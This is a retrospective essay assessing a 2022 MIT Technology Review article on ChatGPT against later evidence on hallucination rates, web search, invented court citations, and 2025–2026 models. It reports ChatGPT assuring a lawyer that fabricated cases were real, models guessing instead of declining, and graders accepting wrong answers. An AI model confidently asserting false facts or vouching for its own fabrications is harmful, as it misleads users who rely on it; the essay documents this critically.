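OpenAI's claim at launch in 2022 that reinforcement learning had no source of truth has held up worst in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically. They can have a program compare a model's answer with a known solution, or run the model's code against a set of tests. DeepSeek trained its R1 model partly by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics and coding problems.

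When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out, checked each letter and correctly answered 1. Counting letters is hard partly because language models process text in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as single letters, and working step by step gets around this. In his 2024 explainer, Heaven had expected that future models might be able to check their text as they wrote it and go back when they went wrong.

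A checker catches only the errors it tests for. Code can pass its tests and still contain a bug, and a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning. Some mathematics tests use another language model to grade answers, and these graders sometimes accept long, wrong answers. Giving one point for a correct result and none for anything else also encourages guessing during training, for the same reason it does in a test.

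Step-by-step reasoning is little help with a one-off fact, such as an obscure person's birthday, if the date was never in the training data. Developers can check a model's answers against a list of known birthdays, but this will not teach it dates that aren't on the list. For those dates, training can at most teach the model to say that it doesn't know or to look the answer up.

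## Which of his claims held up, and what did he miss?

Heaven made three points about the future in his article. He expected that GPT-4 would not be a full fix, reported Schulman's hint that ChatGPT might soon search the web, and told readers not to believe everything GPT-4 produced. All three held up, though none was bold. Neither he nor the people who built ChatGPT foresaw that hundreds of millions of people would use it.

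### GPT-4 was better, and still made things up

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. According to its technical report, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on nine internal tests of factual accuracy, which used questions designed to trip models up. In its launch post, OpenAI called this a 40% improvement, which implies that accuracy rose from about 48% to about 67%. GPT-4 therefore still got around a third of these questions wrong, though everyday questions would have been easier. OpenAI warned in the report that the model still invented facts and made reasoning errors.

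Heaven spoke to members of the GPT-4 team an hour after the announcement. In *GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT—but OpenAI won’t say why*, he reported the company's claim that GPT-4 was 60% less likely than GPT-3.5 to make things up. That is hard to reconcile with the technical report, where the share of wrong answers fell by a little over a third. The 60% may come from another test, or it may be a garbled version of the 40% figure. Heaven concluded that OpenAI had improved the technology but had "not fixed it by a long shot".

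His forecast was safe, because a single invented answer would have confirmed it. It also gave no indication of how much better GPT-4 would be at other things. The same article reports that GPT-4 ranked in the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers, while ChatGPT ranked in the 10th. Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face cautioned that such results were hard to judge while OpenAI kept the technical details secret. Three years later, Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) called GPT-4 "a game-changing LLM".

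### Web search arrived in stages

WebGPT, the model Schulman had mentioned, dated from December 2021. It was a version of GPT-3 that typed queries into a text-only browser, followed links, collected quotations and wrote an answer with references. In 56% of comparisons, judges preferred its answers to those of people doing the same task.

ChatGPT got something similar on 23 March 2023, when OpenAI announced a browsing plug-in for a small group of testers, so "within months" was accurate. Microsoft had already launched Bing Chat, a search chatbot that ran on a version of GPT-4, in February. OpenAI extended browsing to paying subscribers in May, withdrew it in July because it could display the full text of paywalled pages, and restored it in September. Free users did not get browsing until 2024. ChatGPT search, a fuller product with links to its sources, opened to subscribers on 31 October 2024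 and to all registered users that December.

Search gives the model text to copy from and the user sources to check, but it also raises expectations of accuracy. In interviews Heaven published in MIT Technology Review in March 2023, Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told him that "even one thing not being factual" had become a big issue for Google and Microsoft, because people expect a search engine to be right.

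### Invented court cases

The best-known example of someone wrongly believing ChatGPT began before GPT-4 was released. On 1 March 2023, a passenger's lawyers in a New York personal injury case, Mata v. Avianca, filed a document that relied on six court decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers had got them from ChatGPT. When he asked whether one of the cases was real, ChatGPT replied that it was and that the others were in reputable legal databases. His question was roughly the check that Murati had recommended to Heaven, and it failed. In June the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

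Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. By November 2025 it listed more than 500 from around the world. It covers all AI tools, not only ChatGPT, and includes only cases where a court noticed the problem, so the number of filings with invented material is probably higher. The count cannot be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI and checked properly.

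Lawyers can look up citations in a database and have a professional duty to do so. Other people whose work depends on accuracy have made the same mistake. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a book about AI and truth in which The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotes, and a reporter covering AI who lost his job for publishing quotes that a chatbot had made up. It also cites a March 2026 paper that found service workers fail to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Heaven had worried about users who could not spot a mistake, but many of these people could have spotted it if they had checked.

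### How often recent models are wrong

ChatGPT has no single error rate because OpenAI and outside testers use different questions, count different things and sometimes let the model search the web.

The most useful figures for ordinary users come from tests on the kinds of questions people actually ask. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, from the GPT-5 system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model), compares GPT-5 with its predecessors. OpenAI says gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking replaced the reasoning model o3.

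| Model, with web browsing | Claims that were wrong | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

Both new models made fewer correct claims per answer than the models they replaced. A shorter answer has less room for a major error, which may account for a little of the improvement in the middle column, but length cannot explain why a smaller share of the claims was wrong.

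The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), citing Mashable, reports that browsing lowered the hallucination rate of GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. The post gives average rates of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. On prompts modeled on real conversations, Aigazine reports that 5.8% of GPT-5.2's answers contained a major error and 0.8% of its claims were wrong. At 5.8%, a person who asks 12 unrelated questions has about an even chance of getting at least one answer with a major error.

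Aigazine reports errors in 7.3% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers and 1.1% of its claims, while the chart above shows 4.8% and 4.5%. The share of wrong claims differs by a factor of four, so models can safely be compared only within one test. OpenAI also used an AI model with web access as the grader, and that model can make mistakes too.

Hallucination rates are much higher on questions chosen to be difficult, such as those in PersonQA, an internal OpenAI test that asks for facts about public figures. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* reports that o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025, hallucinated in 48% of its responses on this test, three times the rate of the older o1. Progress has not been steady, and questions about people, which Heaven thought ChatGPT would refuse, remained a weak point.

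GPT-5.4, released more than three years after ChatGPT, still rarely declined questions it could not answer correctly. Aigazine reports that it got about 50% right on AA-Omniscience, an independent test from the company Artificial Analysis that covers hard factual questions in many fields. Of the questions it did not get right, it answered about 89% wrongly instead of declining, a figure called the hallucination rate. Out of 100 questions, it therefore got about 50 right and 44 or 45 wrong, and declined only five or six.

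Figures for the newest models are harder to interpret. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports on hallucinations in conversations that users had flagged because something seemed to go wrong. The card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, includes an internal hallucination benchmark, but two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

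Heaven's general point about nonsense is still true, but it now applies to a much smaller share of everyday answers. The size of the drop is unknown because nobody ran these tests on the ChatGPT of November 2022. OpenAI's advice has hardly changed. New Kerala's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source* reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recommended treating the chatbot as a second opinion after the release of GPT-5, which OpenAI said gave wrong answers about 10% of the time.

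### A success that surprised its makers

Heaven did not suggest in his launch-day article that ChatGPT might become popular. More than a million people tried it within a few days. In October 2025 Sam Altman said it had 800 million weekly users, roughly a tenth of the world's population.

Heaven went back to OpenAI in early 2023, and all four people he interviewed for MIT Technology Review said ChatGPT's popularity had surprised them. Schulman had expected it to gain a following, but not "this level of mainstream popularity". Fedus knew that many earlier attempts at a general-purpose chatbot had failed, although a private trial had given the team some confidence that people would enjoy this one. Jan Leike still could not explain it: "Like, honestly, we don't understand. We don't know."

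The interviews also suggest why a well-informed reporter would have missed it. Schulman said that ChatGPT's raw abilities were not much different from those of earlier models on standard benchmarks, and Leike said that software developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. Anyone who judged ChatGPT by what the model could do, as Heaven did, would have found a modest update. The large change was in who could use it, since people no longer had to write code or phrase a request as the beginning of a document for the model to continue. They could type what they wanted into a free web page and try again if the answer was wrong. Heaven had described the dialogue format and watched Schulman go back and forth with the program four times, but he treated the format as a way to repair answers, when it was also the main attraction.

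OpenAI had prepared for a small release. Schulman told Heaven that factuality had been the team's biggest concern, "because the model likes to fabricate things". The team reasoned that InstructGPT and similar models were already in use, so ChatGPT only had to be better than those. Before the launch, the team ran what Schulman called limited evaluations and confirmed that ChatGPT seemed "a bit more factual and safe" than the other models. Agarwal said the team had not thought of ChatGPT as a completely new risk.

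That comparison between models leaves out how many people use them. If 800 million people each asked one question a week and 5% of the answers contained a major error, there would be 40 million such answers a week. ChatGPT's popularity, which Heaven had not predicted, therefore made his complaint about made-up answers much more important.

### Other early verdicts

Other reviewers agreed with most of what Heaven said about ChatGPT's quality. James Vincent, reporting for The Verge on the "easily tricked" chatbot, found a fascinating range of new abilities but also weaknesses familiar from older programs. Mike Pearl's review for Mashable on 3 December called ChatGPT "amazing, creative, and totally wrong". When Pearl asked it for the largest country in Central America that isn't Mexico, it answered Guatemala instead of Nicaragua.

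The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were harsher in a post written some time after the first week and republished by Communications of the ACM. They judged ChatGPT not particularly more intelligent than earlier versions of GPT-3 and said it made "all the same kinds of mistakes". It could not reliably count to four, do one-digit arithmetic in a simple word problem or put the events of a story in order. They thought such errors were inevitable in a system trained to produce one plausible word after another. They set up a public collection of errors because they felt some coverage, including a New York Times article by Kevin Roose, had focused on the successes.

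Marcus and Davis also pointed out that ChatGPT's answers vary at random, so the same question may get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. A single example therefore can't establish much, and they wanted broad documentation of errors instead. This applies to Heaven's demonstration, which was a single exchange, though he also had OpenAI's admission that the problem was unsolved.

Heaven's diagnosis, which was mostly limited to invented answers, has held up better than Marcus and Davis's broader one. They attributed failures of arithmetic, counting, physical reasoning and factual accuracy to the same cause. If they had been right, the failures should have persisted together, but models have since become very good at mathematics while continuing to invent facts.

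His article stands out from these other verdicts because he used ChatGPT's faults to predict GPT-4's, at a time when much of the talk about GPT-4 was excited, and because he explained why correcting a chatbot works only for people who already know the answer. Pearl's question about Central America illustrates the second point, since a reader who did not know the correct answer would have had no reason to question the answer "Guatemala."

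### "AI is really good!"

Three years after the launch, Heaven wrote the opening essay for a set of articles that MIT Technology Review's *Hype Correction* describes as a fresh look at what generative AI could and could not do. The essay, reposted as *The Great (And Inevitable) AI Hype Correction of 2025*, is more generous to the technology than his launch-day article. He wrote that "AI is really good!" and cited an image generator that could turn a book chapter into an infographic. He also credited reasoning models with real problem-solving skill and warned against swinging from hype to dismissal.

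Heaven now complained that AI had not lived up to company heads' promises that it would replace office workers and make scientific discoveries. When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, it seemed like "more of the same", and he compared new models to new smartphones, which look much like last year's. He was careful with the evidence on business use. A well-known MIT study had found that 95% of businesses got no value from AI, but he explained that it counted any custom system still at the pilot stage after six months as a failure and left out employees who used chatbots on their own. He mistakenly listed the video generator Sora 2 among the models that OpenAI had shipped before GPT-5, though it came out the month after.

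The essay's strongest claim is that it had "become obvious" that large language models are not the way to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do any cognitive task a person can. To support this, Heaven cited a remark by Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, that language models generalize dramatically worse than people. Heaven illustrated this with the difference between learning to solve a thousand algebra problems and learning to solve any algebra problem.

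In mathematics, events overtook that illustration within a year. Heaven interviewed Kevin Weil, the head of OpenAI's science team, early in 2026. The Decoder, reporting on the interview, recalled that OpenAI executives had recently had to delete posts falsely claiming that GPT-5 had solved unsolved problems, and gave the mathematician Terence Tao's estimate that AI could solve 1% or 2% of open problems with minimal human help. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and said that the model had already helped to solve open problems of long standing. (The published scores are the best that Astra reached at any level of effort, as Fortune points out.)

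A program cannot solve an open problem by recalling the solution, since there is none to recall. Heaven's statement that updates were "no longer the step changes they once were" was also wrong as a guide to 2026. But the results do not settle his claim about general intelligence, because success in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, may not carry over to work that is hard to check. GPT-5.4's habit of guessing, only months earlier, suggests how uneven one model's abilities can be. The verdict also depends on what counts as a language model. Today's systems combine one with reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools, and Heaven could credit the additions for the results. Critics could answer that a language model is still at the center of each system. His claim remains open, so he should not have called it "obvious".

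Heaven's tone changed somewhat in 2026. In his March article on OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher, he noted that such big claims were not new, but he reported the timetable without mockery. OpenAI planned to have a research "intern" by September that could do tasks that take a person a few days, and a full system in 2028. Heaven also quoted Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI, who has no connection to OpenAI and called the ability to hand substantial coding tasks to AI "incredibly useful and incredibly impressive".

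That September, he and his colleague Grace Huckins answered readers' questions after an online event about whether AI could kill everyone. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition published their replies as *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか* (2026). Huckins signed the first reply, so the second is almost certainly Heaven's. He put a reader's chance of dying because of AI at more than zero and mentioned a swarm of AI agents attacking critical infrastructure, which he said no longer felt as far-fetched as it once had. He thought an AI-designed disease or an economic collapse leading to war and famine was possible but unlikely. He flatly said no to the question of whether AI would kill everyone, and compared the idea to apocalyptic science fiction.

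Huckins also thought extinction unlikely, but she was less certain. She observed that the people who had warned of it for years had been uncomfortably accurate about AI's abilities and about the difficulty of making it behave as people want. She thought this was reason enough to take their worst predictions seriously, though it did not prove them.
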